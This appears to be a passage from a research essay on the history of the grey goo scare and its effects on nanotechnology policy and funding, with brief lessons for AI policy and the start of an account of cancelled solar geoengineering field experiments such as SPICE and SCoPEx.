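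The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea that anybody had removed the study. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reported in 2004 that he had published a piece mocking "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits" and others he pictured living in their mothers' basements. He accused them of inventing "an elaborate fantasy" about a "devious cabal". The journal pointed out that another Alliance official had already admitted approaching McCain's staff. Modzelewski had also defended the new wording to a reporter from *US News*, in remarks reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* (the initials stand for molecular nanotechnology). He agreed that self-assembly was already known to be possible, but thought the study could look at "to what extent". He added that nobody in "the legitimate scientific community" was interested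 in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

Tinker's account is credible because he confirmed a claim that the Alliance's own president was laughing at. It establishes that the Alliance asked for the change, although other people may have asked too, and McCain's staff may have had other reasons for agreeing. The Senate's bill had never included the House's study, so the House would have had to fight for it even without the Alliance's request.

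Fear of grey goo doesn't explain the change very well. Tinker talked about returns on investment, and Modzelewski talked about what respectable scientists thought. Congress also kept the clause on self-replicating machines, which was the obvious one to delete if the aim was to keep alarming ideas out of the law. Harper and Holister found it absurd that Congress took runaway nanobots seriously but, in the same Act, excluded any study of whether simple molecular machinery could work. But the Alliance may have got only half of what it wanted, since by Tinker's account it had complained about the self-replicating machines as well.

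Drexler's promises may have hurt him as much as his warnings. Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis on the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's 1959 talk, noted that several "colorful futurist movements" cherished Drexler's ideas, including cryonics and transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology. He thought this was part of the reason mainstream researchers disliked being confused with Drexler. Companies seeking investors would have had reason to avoid that association even without the fear of grey goo.

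Politicians were still happy to use the promises. On 20 November, the day the House accepted the text without the study, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The New Atlantis quoted him as evidence that Congress was really paying for Drexler's vision. The physicist Richard Jones, replying to Keiper's article, called this kind of story "hugely misleading" and argued that the chemists and materials scientists who received the money had not hijacked anybody's programme. Enthusiastic speeches like Burgess's suggest that Congress welcomed Drexler's ideas as a reason to fund nanotechnology even as his own proposal no longer got a hearing, much as psychologists kept some of phrenology but still shut out Combe. However, a few speeches can't establish what 435 representatives thought they were funding.

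### What the National Research Council did with the question

The job of studying self-assembly went to the National Research Council, which carries out most of the National Academies' work for the government. It appointed a committee of 23 people, who held a workshop on the subject in February 2005. They needed only a few paragraphs to answer Congress. Self-assembly was "certainly feasible" for making materials and also feasible for making devices. (A lump of brass is a material, in the committee's terms, and a brass door lock is a device, because its parts do different jobs.)

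The committee then chose to widen its remit and also considered whether manufacturing systems could build complex, multi-component products with molecular precision. This was close to what the House had originally wanted to know.

The committee had a technical reason to go further. Simple self-assembly can't correct mistakes, so errors build up with the number of parts, as they would in the CBN experiments. Even if only one join in a thousand goes wrong, a product with 5,000 joins will be perfect less than 1 per cent of the time. Cooling the mixture reduces the errors but soon makes assembly too slow to be useful. Building something complicated therefore requires a way to control how the parts move or to remove the bad ones. With enough control, the process is no longer simple self-assembly, but the committee couldn't find a clear point at which that change happens.

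Some experiments already showed control over single atoms. In the 1990s, a group at the University of Illinois used a scanning probe to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and by 2004 Australian researchers had used the method to place single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns at this scale, but it saw "a vast gulf" between such slow, difficult work and a factory.

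The committee found Drexler's broader proposals hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. It accepted that his arguments used established science, and it did not point to a specific error in them. But it placed the work outside both ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which mostly designs things that can be built fairly soon. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to modern studies of space elevators. The comparison is only partly flattering, because rockets reached space half a century after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

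The National Research Council committee concluded that researchers could make theoretical calculations about molecular manufacturing, but that the range of chemical reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such systems might eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". So nobody could predict with confidence how perfect or complex the products might be, it found, and nobody could reliably predict the best research path towards systems that would greatly outperform biology. The committee therefore neither endorsed molecular manufacturing nor declared it impossible.

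The committee concluded that the "most appropriate" way forward on experiments was to fund researchers based on their ability to produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". It suggested identifying useful research that biochemists were not already doing, choosing some basic experimental steps, and designing proof-of-principle studies that would have immediate value if they succeeded. Drexler later said the report had found that research in this direction deserved support. Keiper thought this summary was fair, and on that point it is. But the committee also wrote that Drexler's arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan", which is a large reservation for anyone deciding whether to fund him.

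The committee was less willing to take up speculative questions about safety. Congress had told it to consider standards or guidelines for self-replicating machines, the release of such machines, and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. The preface to the National Research Council's full report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), calls an assessment of the more futuristic subjects, including artificial intelligence and "similar topics popularized in science fiction", "premature and speculative at best". It says the committee preferred to address "potential real risks" rather than "perceived risks". Although Congress had removed the study of whether molecular manufacturing could work and kept the study of its dangers, the committee assessed whether it could work and largely left out the dangers.

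The committee's choice was defensible, since it is hard to write a standard for a machine whose speed and failure rate you can't predict. But it meant that neither feasibility nor safety received the separate, detailed study that the House had planned. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that later looked into the field, counted four pages on molecular manufacturing in the whole report.

### How much money each side received

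The 2003 Act authorised about $3.68 billion over four years for five agencies, though Congress decides the actual sums later. The National Science Foundation had the largest share, $1.73 billion, followed by the Department of Energy with $1.46 billion. The Environmental Protection Agency had about $25 million, less than 1 per cent. The $5 million study Tinker objected to would have cost about 0.14 per cent of the total.

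Actual spending was much larger, because the Act left out some of the biggest participants, including the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* puts federal spending at about $20.9 billion from 2001 to 2015. Annual spending peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010 and then fell to about $1.5 billion. Mainstream nanotechnology, at least, did not lose its funding because of grey goo, since annual spending quadrupled in the decade after Bill Joy's essay.

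The organisations devoted to Drexler's programme had far less money than the federal programme. Open Philanthropy found that the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a related non-profit, had $2,194. The federal programme's 2015 budget was roughly 1,800 times their combined revenue.

That ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat. Foresight is a small educational and policy organisation, and nobody expected it to run laboratories. Federal money also paid for research that could help molecular manufacturing, such as work on scanning probe microscopes and on folding DNA into chosen shapes. In 2009, Keiper wrote that no federal research funding had yet gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the exploratory experiments the committee had called for. Jones replied that researchers had done a lot of work on chemical reactions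 with scanning microscopes, "no doubt" some of it with federal money, but that the approach had proved harder and less useful than expected.

Their disagreement matters for judging whether politics damaged the field. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the lack of agreement about feasibility was holding the field back, a gap the House's study might have filled. Jones blamed the slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science, though he accepted that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble getting grants. He also pointed out that the United States did only between a quarter and a third of the world's nanotechnology research, and wrote that the quarrel over Drexler "just isn't relevant" in China, Korea and Japan.

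If the NanoBusiness Alliance had blocked a promising line of research, scientists in Asia would have been free to pursue it, and by Jones's account they followed the technology wherever it led. Funders abroad may have copied American priorities, so the comparison with Asia isn't a clean test, but it suggests that the difficulty of the chemistry slowed molecular manufacturing more than the Alliance did.

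### Grey goo and nanoparticles in Britain

Campaigners started the argument in Britain. The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It objected mainly that companies were selling very small particles before anyone knew whether the particles were toxic. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least one campaign group wanted a moratorium on research as well as on new products.

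Prince Charles took up the subject in 2003, and newspapers reported that he feared grey goo. Anthony Seaton, a professor of medicine at the University of Aberdeen, later recalled that the prince had "put the royal seal of approval" on those fears. Charles wrote in 2004 that he had never used the phrase and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. His actual concerns were closer to the ETC Group's, but grey goo was easier to put in a headline than particle toxicity.

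The government asked the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of science) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Many participants at a workshop they held during the inquiry thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some experts there were more worried that nanotubes (hollow cylinders a few billionths of a metre across) and other nanoparticles might be hazardous in unpredictable ways.

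The two academies published their report on 29 July 2004. They dealt with grey goo in a short appendix, Annex D, which relied partly on the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist. They found "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed journals, and no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or companies. They noted that no funding agency supported such work, and advised regulators to concentrate on more immediate concerns.

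The lack of funding gave regulators a good reason to look elsewhere, since an official with a small staff should not spend time on machines that nobody is trying to build. But a lack of funding is poor evidence about whether the machines are possible. Huw Price described the trap: funders may avoid a subject because of its reputation, and critics can then cite the lack of funding as proof that the subject has no merit. Open Philanthropy also thought that the academies' criticisms were aimed at Drexler's earlier idea of small, mobile assemblers and might not apply to his later factory design.

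The academies were much more concerned about nanoparticles. If you cut a grain into pieces a hundred times narrower, the same weight of material has a hundred times the surface on which reactions can happen. Small particles can also reach parts of the body that larger ones can't. A substance that is safe as a coarse powder may therefore need separate tests as nanoparticles. The academies recommended that regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, which would oblige companies to test them. They also wanted governments to ban the release of free nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater until scientists knew more about the effects.

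Seaton, a member of the working group, described its methods in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), a collection of essays written five years after the report. The physicists could deal with grey goo "from first principles", but nobody could do the same for nanoparticles because scientists knew too little about how small particles affect human cells. The group instead reasoned by analogy, comparing carbon nanotubes to asbestos fibres and rounder nanoparticles to the particles in air pollution.

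### Did the scare do harm or good?

On one reading of this history, grey goo drove serious study of a powerful technology out of public policy. In the United States, lobbyists had the only official study of molecular manufacturing rewritten before it began. A national committee recommended experiments in 2006, but on Keiper's evidence they had received no federal money three years later. In Britain, the academies dismissed the subject in an appendix about grey goo, its least likely danger. It was possible to reject grey goo and still take the technology seriously. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), published a few days after the British report, treated grey goo as probably "wide of the mark" but suggested that "radical nanotechnology" could still bring great benefits.

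The damage was smaller than this history suggests. By Keiper's account, there was no working programme for Congress to cancel. The National Research Council still examined the technology, and the three-year study the House had planned might not have concluded much more than "cannot be reliably predicted". There is also little evidence that fear was responsible in the United States, where the known lobbyists gave commercial reasons. The evidence is stronger in Britain, where the academies wrote an annex specifically about grey goo, although they gave scientific reasons for dismissing it.

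On the opposite reading, the scare accidentally led to useful safety work. Seaton believed that without the academies' report, nanotechnology might have suffered a fight like the one over genetically modified crops. He saw opposing sides forming, with pressure groups raising a range of fears and calling for a moratorium. After the report, he wrote, the main anxieties subsided and commercial development "proceeded apace". Andrew Maynard, a scientist who had helped lead the US government's work on nanotechnology safety, listed what followed: new European research programmes, technical standards, more studies of health effects and moves towards tighter regulation in Europe and the United States. He could not imagine so much activity without the report.

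Both men had reasons to think well of the report, since Seaton helped to write it and Maynard had submitted comments for it. Maynard still criticised what governments did next. In 2009 Britain still had no dedicated centre for research on the risks of nanomaterials, and funders had neglected the advice on carbon nanotubes. He cited a count of 45 places worldwide where people were releasing free nanoparticles to clean soil or groundwater, a practice the academies had wanted governments to prohibit.

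How much grey goo contributed to the safety work is also uncertain. Toxicologists were already finding hints that nanoparticles could cause unusual harm, and the ETC Group was campaigning about them, so some inquiry would probably have happened without talk of runaway machines. Grey goo, the prince and Crichton's novel more plausibly affected the timing. Maynard recalled that *Prey* had sent the nanotechnology community "into a tizzy" about a possible public backlash, and people who expect a backlash have a strong reason to commission a reassuring report.

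The value of the rules is also hard to judge. Maynard and Seaton both said in 2009 that, as far as anyone knew, engineered nanoparticles had not harmed anybody. The precautions may have worked, or most of the particles may have been harmless. It may also have been too early to tell, since the diseases caused by asbestos usually take decades to appear. Seaton thought the danger small compared with pandemics, alcohol or ordinary air pollution, and was less enthusiastic than his colleagues about the amount of money they requested.

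Funders could have supported molecular manufacturing as well as safety work on nanoparticles, because it needed comparatively little money. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field of molecular manufacturing. That is $15 million a year, or about 1 per cent of what the US government spent on nanotechnology in 2015.

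## Drexler's regret, and whether the phrase did the damage

Drexler came to think that grey goo had hurt his subject. In June 2004, a few weeks before the British academies reported, he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in a journal of the Institute of Physics. The Institute announced it under the headline "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". The *Sydney Morning Herald* reported that the scientist who first raised the alarm now saw nothing to fear from nanotechnology, and two sentences later that he feared its use in weapons. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, Drexler (2004) complained about this muddle and explained what he did regret.

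### What Drexler took back

Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with machines that cannot copy themselves. Nobody would then have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires.

Drexler proposed a factory that works in stages, so that tiny machines could make large things without first copying themselves. *The Reluctant Visionary* (2013), a book review from the Foundation for Economic Education, describes a garage-sized version that makes cars. The last stage joins full-size parts. The stage before it makes parts about half that size and works about twice as fast, and the pattern continues down to molecules.

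Thirty halvings take a metre down to about a nanometre, so a factory would need roughly 30 stages to build a car from molecules. Eight pieces of half the width fill the volume of one part. The machines that make these pieces work twice as fast, so the factory needs four times as many of them. If each takes up an eighth of the space, the whole stage is half the size of the one it supplies, which keeps the factory compact. The machines are fixed in place and run on prepared chemicals, so one that broke loose could not run on leaves. The process is called "exponential" because a factory could still make the parts for a second factory, but somebody would have to supply the chemicals.

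In *Times Higher Education*, Drexler called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He still held that no physical law forbids runaway replication, but he thought the scenario drew attention away from the greater danger of what people might choose to do with powerful technologies while companies and countries compete.

Drexler did not regret giving a warning. In 1986 he had feared that people would be so excited by the benefits of molecular manufacturing, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore its dangers, so he sketched a worst case. In 2004 he still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave the risks out. But he would have chosen a less catchy name and started describing the technology as desktop factories sooner. People might then have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet instead of a swarm.

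The duller name Drexler suggested, "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", is harder to remember and describes a different danger. His famous sentence in 1986 was about accidents, while the new name refers to replicators that somebody builds on purpose, the danger Freitas's analysis had pointed to in 2000. So Drexler was correcting the content of his warning as well as its tone. But he had wanted readers to stop and think about the risks, and fewer of them would have done so over a phrase they couldn't remember.

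### How his account changed

Drexler's later accounts put less of the blame on his own writing. In 2004 he told BBC News that he had underestimated how popular swarms of nanobots would become in fiction, and had not expected that efforts to calm people would lead scientists to deny that feasible technologies were feasible. *No gooey nonsense* (Drexler, 2008), a comment on a journal article, called the scenarios "popular fantasies" that had grown out of "a few quite different statements" in his first book. Popular writers did add swarms that hunt people, but this account is hard to reconcile with the book's passage on grey goo, since the basic scenario and its name were Drexler's.

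In his 2013 book, *Radical Abundance*, Drexler replaced the word "nanotechnology" with "atomically precise manufacturing". The historian Patrick McCray wrote in *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013) that Drexler was moving away from a word he thought had become much too politicized. According to FEE, Drexler's book describes Smalley as "the leading critic of what were wrongly said to be my views", and Drexler portrays him in the notes as a main source of the fear of deadly nanobots. This is partly fair, since Smalley kept attacking nanobots after Drexler had moved on to factories, but Smalley had come across the idea in an earlier book of Drexler's.

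In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler also asked readers who felt an urge to share their excitement to "please lie down until the urge passes". He explained that most grand ideas promoted by excited people turn out to be wrong, so others usually dismiss them without examining them. He restrained his own enthusiasm in the book, and the reviewer at Fourmilab, a sympathetic website, thought that much of it read like a think-tank paper with half a dozen authors.

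Drexler worried in 1986 that enthusiasm would blind people to the dangers, but by 2013 he thought it made them dismiss the whole subject. If his later view was right, his promises did some of the damage he had blamed on grey goo in 2004.

### Whether the public was frightened

In 2004 Drexler said that talk of grey goo had "spurred fears that have hampered rational public debate". A researcher writing in Physics World that summer also thought grey goo had triggered much of the public's doubt about nanotechnology. Social scientists were just beginning to ask the public what it thought of nanotechnology.

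Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University reported the first representative national survey on nanotechnology in 2004. They interviewed 1,536 American adults by telephone. Most people knew little about nanotechnology. They expected more benefits than risks, and felt hopeful rather than worried. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. They also had little trust in business leaders to protect their health. The margin of error for a sample of that size should be about 2.5 percentage points. Multimedia Research's review *Nanotechnology and the Public* notes that several papers on early public opinion use these same interviews. Those papers therefore do not count as separate confirmations.

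Drexler's own Foresight Institute welcomed the results in a press release, *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004), issued five weeks after his article. It praised Americans for clearly understanding the technology's benefits and drawbacks. The institute could hardly have believed this if it thought ordinary Americans were panicking about grey goo.

Other early studies had similar results. In autumn 2004, Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein interviewed more than 700 American adults by telephone. *How the Public Makes Sense of Nanotechnology* (2005) reports that people's general beliefs and their education about the technology were likely to affect support for it. A study by Macoubrie, summarized in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005), found that people were keen on medical uses but concerned about the lack of research on long-term effects on health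 and the environment. They wanted government and companies to be able to manage the risks. These are sensible worries about product safety, similar to those the British academies took up.

Many people had no existing opinion of nanotechnology that a scare could change. McCray (2013) notes in *Let Us Prey* that in a 2006 survey for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, 42 per cent of Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology and another 27 per cent just a little. This limits what the surveys can prove. Someone who has just learned what nanotechnology is may sound hopeful on the telephone and change their mind after one bad news story. We also can't infer from American results what people in Britain thought after the headlines about Prince Charles. And a national average can miss a small, dangerous group. Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley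 recall in The Conversation that environmental extremists ran a bombing campaign against nanotechnology researchers.

Still, the public was much calmer than many nanotechnologists feared. Arie Rip, a philosopher of science at the University of Twente, called their fear "nanophobia-phobia". In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) he discussed it as one of several "folk theories", generalisations that people in a field act on without checking them systematically.

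One such theory was that the public's reaction to a new technology moves from "wow" to "yuck", as it supposedly had with genetically modified crops. The chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress in 2003 that this was a powerful lesson for nanotechnology. Rip replied that the history was wrong, because genetic engineering had critics from the beginning. In *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones thought Rip's most telling example was the widespread fear among insiders that a film of Crichton's *Prey* would set off a backlash.

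Rip had evidence that the novel had the opposite effect. According to *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), a summary of his article, more of the novel's readers finished it interested in nanotechnology and positive about the field. People who choose a thriller about technology may already like technology, so this does not show how other people would have reacted. A more useful comparison comes from studies Rip did in 1982, which found that the public was less enthusiastic about chemistry than chemists were, but also much less hostile than chemists expected.

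Grey goo could also do harm through nanophobia-phobia, because a lobbyist or programme manager who expects the public to panic may drop a subject even if the public has never heard of it. In another 2004 paper, *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, Drexler wrote that the coalition of researchers funded under the new label feared public concern about the dangers of his original idea. That claim fits the surveys better than his complaint about public debate does.

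It also suggests that hiding the risks may have been unnecessary. Cobb later surveyed Americans about using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. NC State reports that people who knew something about the subject supported it more when they read balanced information on risks and benefits. This was a single survey about one use of nanotechnology and did not test grey goo, but it is evidence against the assumption that any mention of danger reduces support.

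### Whether the phrase was to blame

According to the Foresight Institute, Joy's essay raised the alarm in April 2000 and made Smalley fear for government funding, so in September 2001 he tried to end the worry by arguing that the machines were impossible. The three tests for blaming a warning give this account some support.

The order of events fits the claim that the phrase did the damage, but the ridicule began before the phrase was famous. Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, traces it through *Scientific American*, which published a profile in 1996 portraying Drexler and his followers as comic eccentrics. That was ten years after *Engines of Creation* but four years before Joy made grey goo famous. The 2001 issue that carried Smalley's article also had a piece mocking the idea that nanotechnology could help frozen bodies escape death. The magazine's writers were ridiculing Drexler's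 promises at least as much as his warning.

Smalley and the British academies spoke openly about runaway machines, while the American lobbyists behind the change to the 2003 Act talked about markets and respectability. In Toumey's account, keeping its distance from assemblers protected the federal programme from the accusation of spending taxpayers' money on "preposterous fantasies". The Americans' stated reasons may have hidden a fear of bad publicity, and Rip's work makes that more plausible, but most of the American evidence suggests a wish to look serious rather than safe.

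The word "nanotechnology" was also worth a lot of money. President Clinton announced the national programme in January 2000 with an initial $500 million, and quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one. Fourmilab points out that the official plan defined the essence of nanotechnology as working "atom by atom", before researchers with other interests redefined it. Drexler complained that the definition had grown to include any technology with nanoscale features, so specialists could attach Feynman's mystique to unrelated work. He was an interested party, but the incentive he described was real. A chemist who benefited from the new label had reason to keep the word and disown the man who had popularised it, even if the public was not afraid of him.

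In *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011), Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin see the Drexler–Smalley exchange as part of this struggle over what counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it. They also examine the role of "para-scientific media", their term for publications such as *Chemical & Engineering News* that are close to the scientific journals but also address other readers. In their view, people at these publications recruited both men and turned a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposite positions. The resulting controversy attracted an audience and influenced policy and research.

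This helps to explain why so few people heard the National Research Council's modest answer in 2006, that nobody could yet predict how far the chemistry would go. Claims that something is "impossible" or "inevitable" make a better feature article than an answer like that. However, a close study of one debate can't show how many grants or votes the debate changed. The study also leaves some responsibility with the two men, whose letters were quite polarised even without editing.

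If Drexler had used his duller name instead of "grey goo" in 1986, Joy could still have written about self-replicating machines and Crichton about swarms. The researchers competing for federal money would still have wanted the word "nanotechnology". Most importantly, Drexler would still have had no experiment to show Smalley in 2003.

Drexler himself has since described a large technical obstacle, which a better name for runaway replicators would not have removed. In 1981 he proposed designing proteins as a first step towards molecular machines. In a 2024 post, *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies*, he wrote that protein design had proved "remarkably difficult" until deep learning made it much easier. He now expects AI to set the pace of the later steps as well. He has not given up the political explanation, since he still complains in the post that others "hijacked"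 the word "nanotechnology" for research on materials.

Related research did well under other names, although GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found little explicit academic attention to Drexler's programme. The stigma seems to have attached to Drexler and his vocabulary more than to the methods he needed. This is a milder version of what Huw Price calls a reputation trap, because a young chemist could work on the methods without mentioning assemblers.

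I think the phrase "grey goo" made Drexler easier to dismiss and made his quarrel with Smalley worse, but there is only a weak case that it delayed a working technology by much. His habit of promising near-immortality and his lack of experiments probably did more harm, and the money would have drawn rivals to the word "nanotechnology" anyway.

### Lessons for AI

Drexler now writes about AI, and he seems to have applied his own lesson. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* describes how he rejects the assumption that transformative AI must be a single agent with drives of its own. As when he moved from nanobots to factories, he replaces a creature that acts for itself with equipment that people direct. Describing the most likely system first is good advice if you know which system that is. In nanotechnology Drexler could appeal to manufacturing efficiency, but efficiency does not determine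 which AI systems get built if people find independent agents useful and build them anyway.

Maynard and Dudley drew a different lesson in a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, which they summarized in The Conversation. They credited nanotechnology's success partly to the wide range of people involved. Government agencies brought together researchers, companies, activists, teachers and members of the public, which led to partnerships and agreed standards. They thought AI policy was much more exclusive, because the White House consulted company chiefs and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They argued that people outside a field often understand its implications well, even if they don't understand its details.

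That is sensible advice, but nanotechnology is weak evidence for it. Maynard helped run the effort he praises, and a public that had barely heard of nanotechnology might have left the field alone without any consultation. The participation also had limits, since inviting many people to a discussion doesn't help much if somebody has already taken the awkward question off the agenda. Maynard and Dudley cite the 2003 Act as having codified the commitment to participation, but a trade group had asked Congress to remove the study of molecular manufacturing from that law.

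The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* argues that nanotechnology survived because the useful science didn't depend on the picture of tiny robots. Companies could drop the prefix "nano" and sell the same work as television screens or vaccines. Patient public funding also helped, at more than $45 billion since 2001 by the highest estimate. According to the essay, AI researchers would find stigma harder to escape than nanotechnology researchers did, because the claim that machines can think is part of the field's name and of the product people use. Most of AI's money is also private, and investors may react more sharply than a government programme if they lose confidence.

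Rip's findings are useful to anyone keeping quiet about an AI risk for fear of causing a panic. Such people should find out what the public thinks before assuming it will panic, because scientists have misjudged public opinion at least twice, about chemistry and about nanotechnology. The survey results don't apply directly to AI, since many people now form their opinions of AI by using it, while nobody was using an assembler in 2004.

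The biggest difference is that people can test existing AI systems, whereas Drexler had no assembler to show his critics in 1986. Someone who suspects that an AI model will deceive its users can set up a test, publish the results and let critics repeat it. This makes a warning harder to dismiss as science fiction, and also easier to refute. Testing helps less with warnings about systems far more capable than any that exist, because the person giving the warning still has to extrapolate, as Drexler did. Even then, they can say which test results from present-day systems would make them more or less worried.

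## Three geoengineering field experiments that were cancelled

Drexler and Smalley argued about machines that nobody could build, so there were no grey goo experiments to stop. Critics of solar geoengineering have warned against the research itself, and three outdoor experiments they opposed ended between 2012 and 2024. British scientists had planned one and Harvard scientists another, while the third was already under way in California.

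Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. The best-known proposal would imitate large volcanic eruptions by putting fine particles into the stratosphere, which begins roughly 15 kilometres up. Another would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them reflect more light. Neither would remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic.

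### What the critics feared

The Saami Council's two-page letter of February 2021, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation*, sets out most of the critics' fears. The council represents organisations of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-west Russia. Three Swedish environmental groups also signed the letter.

The letter warned of "termination shock", the abrupt warming that would follow if solar geoengineering suddenly stopped. Particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. Suppose particles had held back one degree of warming for fifty years while emissions continued. If a war then grounded the aircraft that delivered them, most of that degree could arrive within a couple of decades, leaving farmers and wildlife much less time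 to adapt. The signatories concluded that the world might have to keep the system running for centuries or even millennia.

They also feared devastating changes to weather that would affect food and water for billions of people. Sunlight drives evaporation, so dimming it changes rainfall as well as temperature, and the changes vary by region. Some researchers share this worry. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer who worked on the British experiment, imagined China trying geoengineering to rescue a failing monsoon, and India blaming China when the Indian monsoon then failed. The letter's phrase for this risk is "unmanageable geopolitical tensions."

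Abrupt warming and failed monsoons could happen only if somebody used the technology on a large scale, but two other objections apply to research as well. One is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when you think you are insured. A government might relax its plans to cut emissions as soon as scientists made a cheap remedy look likely, even if nobody ever used it. The other is that research may gradually lead to deployment, because each experiment produces equipment, as well as experts and funders who have a reason to want the next one.

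The letter listed most of these dangers in a footnote and did not estimate how likely any of them was. That is normal for a protest letter, but readers cannot tell from it how much a particular experiment would add to the risk.

### SPICE and the two baths of water

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, was a British project that three public research councils agreed to fund in 2010. Its researchers wanted to find particles that reflect sunlight well, work out how to deliver them and model the effects. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* gives the cost as £1.6 million and describes the proposed delivery method, a 20-kilometre pipe that would carry sulphur to the stratosphere.

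The field test would have used a tethered balloon to hold up a one-kilometre hose, one-twentieth of that height. The team planned to pump 150 litres of water through it over about an hour and a half. According to The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, the aim was to measure how the balloon and hose moved in different winds. The water could not affect the climate, and the main physical risk was a balloon accident over an empty field.

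The councils had expected controversy, so they required the project to pass a review, called a "stage gate", before the team could spend the money. The review panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and somebody from a civil society group. Most of the dispute was about which of two accurate descriptions of the trial mattered. Slides published by the National Academies include both, "a balloon 1 km high spraying water" and "UK's 1st field trial of climate-engineering technology".

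The team announced the trial in mid-September 2011. Physics Today's *UK geoengineering project put on hold* (2011) reports that the project's advisers postponed it later that month to allow more public discussion. Objectors had argued that it would divert political and scientific effort from cutting emissions.

Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the panel, and Richard Owen, who designed the review, published an account in *Nature* that November. Matthew Watson, the Bristol earth scientist who led SPICE, quoted their criticisms on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011). Macnaghten and Owen thought the councils should have had the framework in place before anyone conceived the project, and should have provided for the social research sooner. By their own account, the overseers also let the team announce a test date too early, before the project had met the review's conditions and had permission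 to go ahead.

Watson called off the test in May 2012, with the agreement of all the project partners. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, he said it was "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment". But no international rules for such work existed, and he felt that even a harmless demonstration of the technology was somewhat premature. Many of his colleagues disagreed, arguing that aircraft could already carry sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere, so the hose would not make anything new possible.

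His other main reason was a patent application. The SPICE partners had agreed not to patent or profit from their results. A year into the project, they learned that somebody had applied for a patent on the delivery system before SPICE was proposed. *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012), a *Nature* report republished by Geoengineering Monitor, named the applicant as Peter Davidson, a consultant on the Isle of Man. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* says that two members of the team were behind the application. Watson said the news caused many members "significant discomfort".

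Hunt defended the application by saying that engineers routinely patent their ideas and that he would be far more afraid if an oil company filed first. He said any revenue would go into a trust for climate charities. He may have been sincere, but the project had asked the public to trust that nobody involved stood to gain from geoengineering, and the late disclosure undermined that trust.

It is hard to say which reason decided the matter. Watson pointed out that any further delay would amount to cancellation, because the results would be worth less as the project neared its end. Peter Cox, a climate scientist at Exeter, said the test had never cleared the stage gate, which alone was enough to postpone it. Hunt said the team had simply had enough of waiting for the research council. *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a university case study written for the REF, credits Owen and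 Macnaghten's framework with the withdrawal. The REF is a national assessment that rewards British universities for influence outside academia, so the university had an incentive to claim the result.

The loss to science was small. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, called the balloon "an optional extra" to the rest of SPICE. The rest was scientifically much more important, and it continued in laboratories and computer models. Hunt's group tested kites instead of the balloon.

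### Harvard's balloon and the flight from Kiruna

The Harvard experiment was meant to answer a scientific question rather than test delivery equipment. Dykema, Keith and colleagues proposed it in *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment* (2014) as a way to understand the risks of solar geoengineering, and the paper's title gave the project its name, SCoPEx.

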